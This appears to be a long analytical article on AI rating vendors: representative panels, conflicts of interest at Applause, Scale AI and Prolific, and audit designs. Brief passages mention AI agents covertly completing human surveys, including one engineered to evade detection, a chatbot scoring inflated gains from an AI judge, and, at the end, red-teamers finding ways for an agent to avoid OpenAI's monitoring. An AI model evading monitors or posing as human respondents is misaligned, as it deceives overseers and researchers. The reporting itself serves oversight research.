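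effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 1,000 ratings from 1,000 people, this is 1,000² / 2,562.5, or about 390. The margin of error grows from about three percentage points to about five.

Petrova and colleagues used a more elaborate version to rank models. They estimated each model's general appeal, added adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, and averaged these according to each group's share of the census. Census weights are right for a product that everyone uses, but a banking app for pensioners needs weights based on its own customers.

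Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample. None of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey was 65 or older, so weighting their ratings couldn't show what people that age think. Weighting also assumes that the people in a group who do crowd work are like those who don't. A 70-year-old who rates chatbots online may have much more in common with younger evaluators than with most 70-year-olds.

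#### Separate results

A vendor can also report each group's result separately, which leaves the client to decide whose preferences should count. A margin of error of five points requires about 385 people per group, or nearly 8,500 for 22 separate groups. One person can belong to several groups, which lowers the total.

When a vendor compares many groups, some differences will appear by chance. If 22 groups are the same and the vendor tests each independently at the usual 5 percent level, there is a 68 percent chance of at least one false alarm. In Aquilina and colleagues' full sample, fathers seemed to see more distress than outsiders did, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing six communities.

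Very small groups of raters provide almost no information. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) estimated how combinations of rater characteristics affected safety ratings. For one rare combination involving Latine raters, the estimated effect was close to zero, but the interval ran from −3.8 to 3.1. The estimated chance was 51 percent that the effect went in one direction rather than the other, and 40 percent that it was large.

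Small groups are also a privacy risk. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found that demographic information mainly improved predictions for people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, because the model was using the combination to identify them. A client who receives individual ratings with those four details might be able to identify people the same way, even without names. The vendor can merge small groups or report only totals, but then the client can't check the smallest groups or try different weights.

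#### Simulated evaluators

Simulating the missing people with a language model avoids most of these costs. Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each of their 530 participants in the same experiment. It reproduced the overall ranking of the four versions but predicted individual judgments far less well than people's own repeated answers would have. Compared with the real users, the simulated ones were also much more alike and talked about different things.

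In Aquilina and colleagues' study, telling models which community a post came from made them less likely to exaggerate distress but more likely to miss it. A simulated group may be useful for trying out a questionnaire, but a client who counts it towards a diverse panel is adding a model's portrayal of those people rather than their own opinions.

### A large pool and a diverse panel

Vendors often present the size of their community as evidence of diversity. In 2023, Applause said its global community of testers helped clients gather diverse data and reduce bias. It didn't give the age, nationality or education of the people on any panel.

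A large pool makes it easier to fill quotas, but it doesn't make a small panel representative. Suppose 2 percent of a vendor's 1.5 million people, or 30,000, are over 65. That is enough to fill almost any quota, but a panel of 50 picked at random from the whole pool would include only one of them on average, and there is a 36 percent chance it would include none. If the vendor instead takes the first 50 who accept, the panel will probably have too many people who watch for new tasks all day.

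Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited evaluators through Prolific, whose workers outside the United States and Britain came mostly from Europe and North America, with a few countries dominating. To stop the most active workforces from filling the panel, the researchers set up 33 separate studies, each limited to one country. Their samples for the United States and Britain were meant to match the census but still differed slightly from it, and everyone in the study spoke English.

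Applause's *The Rise of Red Teaming for Testing Generative AI* made much the same point in January 2024. It recommends recruiting general testers by demographic characteristics and says, "It is insufficient to have access to a large pool of testers." The article adds that clients also need people who have been screened and fit the job, and then offers Applause's own pool as the solution. The company's panel of 30 chief financial officers suggests that it can recruit hard-to-find people quickly. To judge whether those 30 resembled the client's customers, the client would also need to know what kinds of company they worked for, where, and how many of the ratings each supplied.

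## Conflicts of interest when a vendor tests, supplies and sells

Clients learn who was on a panel and how good its ratings were mostly from the vendor that sold it to them. The vendor has a conflict of interest if it could gain from an inaccurate result. Five such conflicts are common.

| Conflict | How it could bend a result |
|---|---|
| The vendor grades its own evaluators | It reports the measure that makes them look best |
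| The developer pays for the assessment | The vendor settles doubtful cases in the developer's favour |
| The vendor finds faults and sells the remedy | It exaggerates the faults, then overrates its own repair |
| The vendor sells training data and publishes tests | Its customers' models have already learned what its test writers like |
| A customer's rival owns part of the vendor | The rival learns other customers' plans, or its models get a friendlier test |

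A vendor can bias an evaluation without lying. An evaluation involves many small decisions, such as which prompts to include and how to count a tie, and the vendor could defend each one even if most of them favored the same result.

A price list may be enough to show that a vendor has a conflict of interest, but showing that the conflict distorted a result is much harder. A panel with no stake in the result would have to rate the same outputs and reach a different answer. Even then, the two panels might differ for other reasons, as the crowd and expert raters may have on SummEval.

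### What Applause's independence covers

Applause says it has "no stake in any model, platform or outcome" (*Generative AI Testing Services That Go Beyond the Lab*). It also says it is "not a model vendor grading its own homework" (*Expert-Led AI Evaluation Services for Real-World Readiness*).

Applause has an advantage as an evaluator because it doesn't make models. Google gains if evaluators prefer Gemini to ChatGPT, but Applause doesn't. Applause also uses LLM judges from different developers, so a model's answers aren't judged only by that model. But its claim to have no stake in any outcome is overstated, because it checks its own evaluators, is paid by the company whose product it tests, and offers to help fix the problems it finds.

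#### Checking its own evaluators

A new client of Applause starts with a short trial project. Applause designs the rubric with the client's team, assembles a "golden dataset" of reference cases, runs the evaluation, and delivers a baseline report with "a reliability figure". It also offers to measure how well its evaluators agree and to verify their qualifications, so the company that chose the evaluators also assesses their work.

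Suppose two evaluators rate the same 200 answers. They agree on 92 percent of the 150 ordinary answers and 60 percent of the 50 unusual ones, or 84 percent overall. If the vendor uses the unusual answers to improve the rubric and leaves them out of the calculation, it can report 92 percent. Using unclear cases to improve the rubric is sensible, but the reported figure then excludes the kinds of unusual questions that the client's users will still ask.

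Applause also advertises an end-to-end error rate below 2 to 3 percent. That rate depends on who decides what counts as an error. If Applause's own experts supply the reference answers, the rate excludes any mistakes they share with its evaluators.

#### Taking a fee from the developer

Applause argues in *Address AI Vulnerabilities Before They Cause Harm* that because it isn't a model provider, its findings are "not influenced by a commercial interest in your model performing well," but the company does have a commercial interest in the client coming back.

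Whether that encourages flattery depends on who will read the report. A team that wants to find faults before its users do would probably drop a vendor that missed a serious one. A company that needs a report for outsiders may prefer good news. This risk is familiar in other industries, and researchers have run experiments on who pays the auditor. Applause serves both kinds of client, since it also promises data that clients can defend to "a regulator, an auditor or your board."

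A vendor could give a client the result it wants without changing any ratings, by choosing how to count ties after seeing the data. Suppose evaluators prefer a new model on 480 of 1,000 prompts and the old one on 390, with 130 ties. If the vendor leaves out the ties, the new model wins 55.2 percent of the time (480 of 870). If it counts each tie as half a win, the figure is 54.5 percent. If the model needs 55 percent to be released, as in the earlier example, it passes under the first method and fails under the second, though both methods are respectable.

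#### Selling the remedy

Applause lists "fine-tuning datasets if evaluation reveals a training gap" among its optional services. It also recommends fixes for the risks its red teams find, and can retest the system to confirm that the fixes worked. A vendor gains from finding many serious faults before it sells a remedy, and from finding them fixed afterward.

Retests can mislead even if everyone is honest. Applause says clients can use evaluation results to fine-tune a system and as a reference set for testing later versions. If a client trained and retested on the same prompts, the score could rise just because the model had learned those prompts.

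Suppose a model fails 30 of 300 prompts. After fine-tuning, it fails nine of the same 300, but it would fail 24 of 300 new ones. The retest shows a 70 percent drop in failures, while users see a 20 percent drop. The vendor can avoid this discrepancy by retesting with prompts it held back from fine-tuning.

### Selling training data and publishing the tests

Applause usually tests a product for one client, which may never publish the result. Scale AI publishes rankings of models, including models made by companies that have bought its training data.

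Scale AI earns most of its revenue from AI developers, who can pay as much as $100 for one annotation, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). The company also sells red teaming and other tests.

Scale AI launched the rankings in May 2024. In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), it called itself a "third-party model evaluator" and said its private test sets "can't be gamed." Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* now lists more than 20 benchmarks and over 100 models.

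Scale's main published safeguard is against leaks of its test prompts. When Scale tests a model through the developer's servers, the developer could save the prompts and train its next model on them. Scale therefore ranks a model only if its developer has not seen the prompts before. In 2024 it allowed exceptions for some major launches and said it would show those models in grey. It also planned to have outside organisations help review its work.

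For SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, Scale Labs set aside 276 tasks from start-ups' private code and another 858 for future analysis and internal use. Outsiders can run the 731 public tasks, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

These measures keep test questions away from developers, but they don't prevent the people who write the questions from also writing training data.

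Mercor is in a similar position because it supplies experts to AI labs and also publishes a group of benchmarks called APEX. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* mentions that the company has access to APEX prompts it keeps from the public. A lab that Mercor ranks would want to know whether the people who write those prompts also produce data for the lab's competitors. Surge AI sells the same kind of expert data, so any ranking it publishes raises the same question.

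#### Higher scores without a leak

A model can gain an advantage on a vendor's test even if its developer has never seen the test questions. Suppose a vendor's lawyers write 3,000 contract-review tasks, and one developer buys them to train model A. The same lawyers then write 100 new tasks for a public ranking, with ten grading criteria for each. Seven criteria concern the law, such as noticing a missing clause. The other three are based on habits these lawyers share, such as listing assumptions first and ending with a next step.

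| | Criteria about the law | Criteria about habits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, trained on the vendor's tasks | 60% | 95% | 70.5% |
| Model B, trained on other data | 65% | 50% | 60.5% |

Model B is slightly better at law but finishes ten points behind model A. Lawyers in general may want assumptions listed, in which case model A deserves some of its lead. Lawyers who have never worked for the vendor could check this by writing their own criteria for the same 100 tasks.

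Scale works on rubrics for training and testing. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) lists new benchmarks alongside research on rubric-based rewards, in which a model learns by trying to score well on a rubric. In September 2026, Scale Labs described the automatic checks it studies as providing both "evaluation and training signals." This overlap makes technical sense, because a good way to tell whether an answer is right is useful in training as well as testing. However, a customer may be training its model towards the vendor's idea of a good answer, which the vendor's benchmark then measures.

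The people who vote in a ranking can also be the people who make the data. Scale's SEAL Showdown, launched in September 2025, ranks models by the preferences of contributors on Outlier. Voting is voluntary and unpaid, and contributors get free access to leading models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Contributors who have spent months writing answers in the style a customer wants may come to prefer that style.

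Scale AI says it can verify each voter's country, education and profession, so that people can see which models suit users like them. AlgorithmWatch found a trade in Outlier accounts, so the results by country need some caution.

#### A simulation with two language models

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) tried to measure the effect of using the same annotators for training and testing. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the annotators of two competing vendors. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude judged which copy did better.

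| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Changing the judge shifted the result by almost 12 points, even though the researchers hadn't trained either copy on any test items. On the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players and chatbots, the copy trained on Claude's answers led by 81 points when Claude was the judge and trailed by seven when GPT-4o was.

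Bansal and Maini report a "self-bias" of 12.9 percent for GPT-4o and 10.5 percent for Claude. The figures differ because the formula divides the same gap of 93 judgments (407 − 314 and 489 − 396) by different totals, though Bansal and Maini suggest that the difference may reflect how the two judges work. The experiment shows that the judges disagree, but not how much each one favours its own copy. GPT-4o was almost neutral between the two copies, so perhaps all of the bias was Claude's. Or perhaps Claude's copy was much better and GPT-4o underrated it.

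The effect is probably weaker at a real vendor. Thousands of experts have more varied tastes than one language model, and large developers buy data from several vendors. Bansal and Maini also say they didn't see this effect in Scale's rankings at the time. (Maini has a commercial connection of his own, to the data company DatologyAI.)

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that overlap between Scale's tests and the training data it sells creates "artificial performance advantages." But Bansal and Maini, whom they cite, simulated such an advantage and didn't find one in Scale's results.

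Their comparison with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more useful. NIST tests face-recognition systems on secret images and, as a government body, has no commercial stake in the results. Scale also keeps many of its questions secret, but it has sold data to some of the companies it ranks.

A ranking can also be unreliable when the organiser doesn't sell training data. Chatbot Arena relies on public votes, and Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest.

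### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta bought a 49 percent stake in Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that the shares have no voting rights. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but kept a seat on Scale's board.

Scale's other customers had often shared unreleased products and confidential data with the company, and according to Reuters, they feared that Meta could learn their research priorities and plans. Google, Scale's largest customer, had paid it about $150 million in 2024, more than a sixth of Scale's revenue, and had planned to pay about $200 million in 2025. Five sources said that Google intended to leave. Microsoft was also backing away, and one source said Elon Musk's xAI wanted to leave too.

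OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence that customers feared Meta. Its chief financial officer first said it would keep working with Scale, but within days the company confirmed it was phasing the work out. According to a spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), OpenAI had started to withdraw before Meta's investment because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Google had also been looking for other suppliers for more than a year, though the sources told Reuters that it wanted to move all its key contracts because of Meta's deal.

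Scale's competitors were quick to talk about neutrality, which Jonathan Siddharth, chief executive of Turing, called "essential." Handshake's chief executive said demand had "tripled overnight," and Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue. All three companies stood to gain if more customers left Scale, though the executives may well have been right about what customers wanted.

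In Scale's reply, *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) say that Meta gets no access to Scale's internal systems or customers' confidential information. They also say that Wang has no part in daily operations and must keep customers' information confidential and follow rules on stepping aside when his interests conflict. In Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), interim chief executive Jason Droege says Meta has "no preferential access."

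These rules are sensible, and Meta's lack of votes should limit its control. But Meta still owned almost half of Scale, and Wang had been running Scale when customers shared their plans. Customers can't easily check whether he keeps those plans to himself. None of these reports shows that Meta received a customer's secrets. Choosing a vendor without such an owner doesn't guarantee confidentiality either. Mercor lost Meta as a client because of a data breach.

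Meta's investment also matters for Scale's rankings. On Scale Labs' leaderboards, Meta's Muse models come first in finance, law, crisis support, using software tools, and asking for missing information. They take the top three places in finance, law and crisis support, but their lead in tool use is less than one point, well within the margin of error. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lead 12 other leaderboards, including those for coding.

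This pattern could result from a bias towards Meta, or from Meta training its models hard for professional work, with or without Scale's data. The rankings alone can't show which explanation is right. Scale doesn't mention Meta's investment on the page, so a reader who missed the news in 2025 wouldn't know about the possible conflict of interest.

### Surveys that promote the vendor's own service

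Vendors also publish research about problems their services solve. Applause reports, on a page that sells human testing, that 39 percent of organisations lack human input when they evaluate AI. The figure comes from the company's own 2023 to 2026 surveys, and Applause doesn't say on that page which year it applies to.

Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks that existing benchmarks barely cover. Mercor wants to sell tests, so it benefits from showing a large gap in coverage. It counted a task as covered if at least five prompts from 29 benchmarks involved it, and it left out benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is, and it calls the results provisional.

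#### Prolific's study of AI-completed surveys

In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that an AI agent could complete online surveys convincingly. This was bad news for Prolific, which sells access to human participants. In 2026 the company released a study of how often AI was completing surveys.

According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. It flagged around 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. (The abstract of *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* describes 13 samples from 10 platforms, so some of the "companies" must be different samples from the same platform.)

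The flagged responses were mostly poor, but three AI chatbots that the researchers gave the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, therefore thinks the flagged responses probably came from older scripted bots.

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes how Prolific tested its detector. Five AI agents, including one that Prolific's engineers had designed to avoid detection, each completed a survey 25 times. The human participants came from Prolific and had high approval ratings. The detector correctly identified all 125 AI surveys and all 124 human ones. Ordinary attention checks caught only 32 percent of the agents.

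If every survey were a separate test, no mistakes in 125 AI surveys would put the detector's true miss rate probably below about 2.4 percent, and the same limit would apply to its false alarm rate. But 25 runs of the same agent are closer to one test repeated. Prolific didn't choose the five agents at random, and even if they were a random sample of those that fraudsters use, detecting all five would be compatible with missing up to 45 percent of the kinds of agent in use. The test is good evidence that the detector identifies these five agents and rarely flags reliable participants, but weak evidence about how well it detects other agents.

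However, the study's main conclusion doesn't depend on a perfect detector. If the detector flags 1 percent of responses and catches only half of those written by agents, the true share is about 2 percent. For agents to have written 10 percent of responses, the detector would have to miss nine out of ten of the agents' responses.

Prolific funded the study. Two of the authors, including Gordon, work there, and a third used to advise the company. The others are academics who told Retraction Watch that Prolific hadn't paid them. Westwood turned down an invitation to take part. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said no one could verify the study's claims because the company hadn't given outside researchers access to its detector. Natalia Pinzón, who studies online survey data at the University of California, Davis, and wasn't involved, called the work "rigorous" and "well done."

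Pinzón's praise and Westwood's objection are compatible, because the design can be sound even if outsiders can't test the tool on which the main figure depends. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon invites Westwood to run his agent against the detector and complains that Westwood hasn't released his full code either. If Westwood accepted, the test would show whether the detector catches a sixth agent, but outsiders still wouldn't know how the detector works.

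*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, a separate study, reported much higher numbers. Between 6 and 41 percent of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4 percent of people who took the tests in person. The two studies used different tests, and online participants may fail for reasons other than AI, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Both suggest that AI agents are still rare on some platforms.

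Prolific's study also helps sell its service. It found that people from "direct panels," which recruit and manage their own participants, gave better answers than people from marketplaces. Prolific runs a direct panel. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), by Prolific's chief executive, puts the cost of a good respondent at $8.26 from direct panels and $74.43 from marketplaces. This ninefold difference depends on how the researchers defined quality. They registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick flattering measures afterwards, but they could still have chosen measures they expected to favor direct panels. Prolific's HUMAINE comparison, described earlier, could have a similar commercial benefit.

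Prolific guarantees that if its detector flags a participant, the customer gets back twice what that response cost. Few vendors back a claim about quality with money, but Prolific pays only when its own detector flags someone, so it owes nothing for agents the detector misses.

*The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026), from CloudResearch, a competitor that sells fraud detection, cites rates of problematic or fraudulent respondents from 18 to 32 percent on three platforms. These figures are more alarming than Prolific's count of AI agents, but they don't conflict with it because they include human fraud. Still, each company emphasises the findings that help sell its own product. CloudResearch sells a fraud filter and emphasises fraud, while Prolific sells access to participants and emphasises how few of them are bots. Paris acknowledges that "buyers currently can't verify vendor claims."

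### The vendors' best replies

Vendors have some good answers to these concerns, one of which is that they depend on repeat business. The retailer that buys evaluations from Applause every month has many chances to notice poor work, and it could switch vendors if the shopping assistant scored well but customers kept complaining. This works for faults that users report, but less well if the panel preferred a plausible but wrong answer, because shoppers may not notice the mistake either.

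Vendors also risk their reputation when they have a conflict of interest. Google decided to leave Scale within days of the news about Meta's investment, although nobody had shown that Meta had seen Google's data. A vendor with $200 million at stake has a strong reason to avoid conflicts that its customers can see. But Meta's investment was public, and customers are much less likely to find out that the same ten chemists wrote both a benchmark and a competitor's training data.

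Separating test writing from the supply of training data could also produce worse tests. Liu argues that Scale's work with developers, companies and governments gives it "rare visibility" into how AI systems behave. Few people can write a chemistry problem that is hard for the best models, and AI developers want many of the same people to produce training data. A vendor that barred its best chemists from writing tests would avoid the overlap, but its tests might contain more mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam showed that hard questions need experts with enough time to check them. The people who find a model's faults may also be best placed to write the examples that fix them.

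Large developers can also judge vendors themselves. OpenAI says Scale lacked the expertise it needed, yet Liu reports that OpenAI recommends Scale's SWE-Bench Pro over an older coding test. A company with its own researchers can compare a vendor's scores with its own tests and with how its users behave. A bank buying its first chatbot evaluation usually has no such researchers, and may have hired the vendor for that reason.

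## How buyers and outsiders can check a vendor

A buyer with no AI researchers, such as a bank, can still learn a lot about the ratings it buys. It needs some items whose answers it already knows and a contract that entitles it to see every individual rating.

### Checks a client can run itself

When a vendor hides gold items in the work, it knows which ones they are and decides what to tell the client about the results. A client can instead mix its own gold items into the batch before sending it. For example, a bank could take a correct answer about overdraft fees, change one figure, and ask evaluators whether the answer is right. It shouldn't send both versions as a pair, because evaluators could tell from two nearly identical answers that they were being tested.

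Fifty such items give only a rough idea of quality. If evaluators get 40 of them right, their true accuracy on items of this kind is probably between 67 and 89 percent. With 160 right out of 200, the range narrows to between 74 and 85 percent. The client also has to keep the items secret afterwards, because a vendor that learns which ones its evaluators missed can correct only those mistakes. A client that wants to help evaluators improve needs a separate set of items for feedback.

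A client can also send some of the same items to a second vendor. Suppose two evaluators from vendor A agree on 75 percent of comparisons, and so do two from vendor B. If an evaluator from A and one from B also agree on about 75 percent, it makes little difference which vendor the client uses. If they agree on only 60 percent, the vendors have probably recruited different kinds of people or interpreted the guidelines differently. Duplicating a tenth of the items adds only about a tenth to the bill.

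Two vendors can still make the same mistakes, particularly if some people work for both. Suppose they disagree on 180 of 1,000 items. Experts could settle those 180, but they should also check some of the other 820. If they check 50 of these and both vendors were wrong on five, there are probably about 80 shared mistakes, although the number could be from about 35 to 175.

A client with only one vendor can have experts re-rate a random sample. The client should draw the sample after the ratings arrive, so that the vendor can't give those items to its best people, and should hide the original ratings from the experts. The precision depends on the number of items sampled and hardly at all on the size of the job. If one rating in ten is wrong, checking 100 ratings measures the error rate to within about six percentage points, and checking 400 measures it to within about three.

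The easiest check is to ask for the individual ratings instead of averages. For each rating, including any the vendor discarded, the file should give a code for the evaluator, the time, the order in which the answers appeared and the version of the guidelines. The client can then see whether a few people did most of the rating, count ties in more than one way, and recalculate agreement with the discarded ratings included.

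### Meta's MENLO project

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used several of these checks to collect ratings in 47 language varieties, including Mexican Spanish and Hindi written in Latin letters. Annotators recruited through outside services scored two chatbot answers to each of 6,423 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. Depending on the prompt, they judged fluency, tone, whether the tone suited the place ("localized tone"), or whether the answer got local facts right ("localized factuality").

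Meta's researchers began with a pilot in five languages that they spoke themselves, and they struggled to agree even with one another on localized tone. They then rewrote the prompts and broke vague ideas into parts, splitting a "helpful" tone, for example, into following the user's instructions and sounding caring. They also built a rating tool that let them test annotators before giving them real work, and trained one or two experts for each language.

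The experts gave annotators feedback specific to their language and supplied gold ratings for some items. When Meta later tested AI judges on the data, it used the experts' ratings as the correct answers where it had them. Following an expert's advice would bring annotators' ratings closer to that expert's gold ratings, so a client that copies this arrangement should have a different expert measure the final quality.

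The table shows how often two ratings of the same answer were within one point of each other, along with Krippendorff's alpha for the finished data.

| Quality | Within one point, pilot (5 languages) | Within one point, final (47 languages) | Alpha, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 76% | 82% | 0.82 |
| Tone | 70% | 77% | 0.86 |
| Localized tone | 75% | 82% | 0.83 |
| Localized factuality | 78% | 78% | 0.84 |
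| Overall | 75% | 80% | 0.84 |

Two people scoring at random would be within one point of each other 52 percent of the time, so the improvement from 75 to 80 percent is useful but modest. In the five pilot languages, agreement on localized tone rose from 75 to 84 percent. German and Hindi each rose from 74 to 92 percent, while Italian fell from 79 to 71. Meta changed the prompts, the guidelines and the tool at about the same time, so readers can't tell from these figures how much the experts' feedback contributed.

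The two measures of agreement are also hard to reconcile. Tone has the lowest agreement by the first measure and the highest alpha. Scores for tone were more spread out, which raises alpha, but that doesn't seem to be enough to explain the gap. Overall, one pair of ratings in five differed by at least two points, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.2. If that figure describes the individual ratings, the version of alpha that squares the distance between ratings can't be much higher than 0.72:

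1 − (0.2 × 2²) / (2 × 1.2²) = 0.72

Whitehouse and colleagues report an alpha of 0.84. They may have used another version of alpha, or the standard deviation may describe averaged scores. Meta has released the dataset, so outsiders can investigate, which they couldn't do with a vendor's summary.

The paper does not report how often annotators agreed with the experts, which would be better evidence of accuracy than either measure in the table.

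Reading individual items can also reveal problems that agreement figures don't show. In one Danish example, a user asks how to read tiny writing on their wrist during an exam. An answer that refused to help with cheating scored 2, and one that offered tips, such as bringing a small magnifying glass if the rules allow it, scored 4. The captions of this example and the next seem to be swapped, so annotators were probably judging tone, and Meta's guidelines for tone discourage preaching. A client who saw only the average tone score wouldn't know that annotators had rated the tips above the refusal.

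Meta also used human raters to check an AI judge. It trained a small chatbot to score higher with one judge trained on the MENLO ratings, then compared the chatbot's answers from before and after its training. In ten languages, the average improvement was 0.86 points according to a second judge trained on the same ratings, but 0.36 according to human raters. A client whose vendor wants to replace people with an LLM judge could ask for the same comparison.

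### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

All of these checks let the client choose and pay the vendor, which is a problem when the client needs a favorable report to show somebody else. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that took the choice of auditor away from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

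Since 1996, Gujarat has required yearly audits from plants with a high potential to pollute. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Under this system, plants in the study paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

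The researchers put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under a new system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

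Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants had reported that 93 percent met the limit for soot and other particles, but the colleges found that 41 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

| Particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Old system | New system |
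|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

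Plants under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was only slightly above.

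The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every plant under the new system got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants could choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat checks. The researchers also warn that the effect could fade over time if auditors and checkers began to collude.

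### What would carry over to AI ratings

Random assignment and central payment don't require anyone to know the right answer, so they could work for any kind of rating. Developers could pay into a fund, and a regulator or industry body could randomly assign each evaluation to one of several approved vendors for a fixed fee. Within a company, a safety team could choose and pay the vendor instead of the product team that wants to release the model. This matters most for reports that outsiders rely on.

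Repeat checks are in one respect easier with chatbots than with factories, because a saved answer stays the same, while a plant's emissions can change in ten days. A second panel can therefore rate exactly what the first one saw. If the answer is simply right or wrong, a specialist with enough time can recheck it, as the engineering college did for the factories.

Questions of taste have no objective measurement to check ratings against, so if a second panel prefers the other answer, that doesn't prove the first panel wrong. A bonus for matching the second panel would reward evaluators for guessing what other people will choose, and would give vendors a reason to drop anyone with unusual preferences. Repeat ratings on these questions can show how much a result depends on the panel, but they shouldn't determine anyone's pay.

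Plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because an honest report could make them lose their electricity, but a developer can ignore a bad rating in a private report.

### What a published result should disclose

People who see only a published score depend on the developer or vendor to tell them about the panel. The table lists what they need to know and what Meta disclosed about MENLO.

| What readers need to know | What Meta disclosed |
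|---|---|
| Who recruited the evaluators | "Third-party services", unnamed |
| How many people took part | Several conflicting figures |
| Where they come from | Native speakers from the region of each language variety |
| What they earned | Pay followed local regulations, no amounts |
| What instructions they had | Rubrics, with examples |
| How many people rated each item | At least three |
| How many people failed the screening | More than 1,000 took it, no number of failures |
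| How well they agreed | Two measures, by quality |
| How well they matched experts | No figure |

A result that compares several developers' models should also name whoever paid for it and any developer to which the vendor sells training data.

The number of evaluators can be hard to establish. The MENLO paper gives a total of 1,934 annotators, but this is the sum of the figures for the four qualities, so anyone who rated both fluency and tone is counted twice. The true number could be as low as 530, the largest of the four figures. A conference poster for the project, *MENLO* (2026), gives it as "450+". They made 81,014 annotations, so the average per person may be anywhere from about 40 to more than 150. This matters because each person's habits influence the result more when the group is small.

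Even so, Meta disclosed more about this panel than most developers do about the people who rate their chatbots, judging by the documentation that *Decoding Alignment* reviewed. Hardly any of the research papers in the count that Harvey and colleagues cite reported repeat ratings by the same people. Neither review covers the whole list above, so it isn't clear how many published results would meet it.

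### Terms for independent evaluators

Some developers have begun to let outside groups that study the risks of AI models see much more than a published report contains. These groups don't check rating vendors, but their contracts show what terms a developer will accept.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

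| | METR at Anthropic | Four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Groups publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

METR's terms at Anthropic look somewhat stronger, although much depends on what counts as "narrow" or "confidential". Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Outside access can produce unwelcome findings. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that two researchers with three weeks of deep access found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring.

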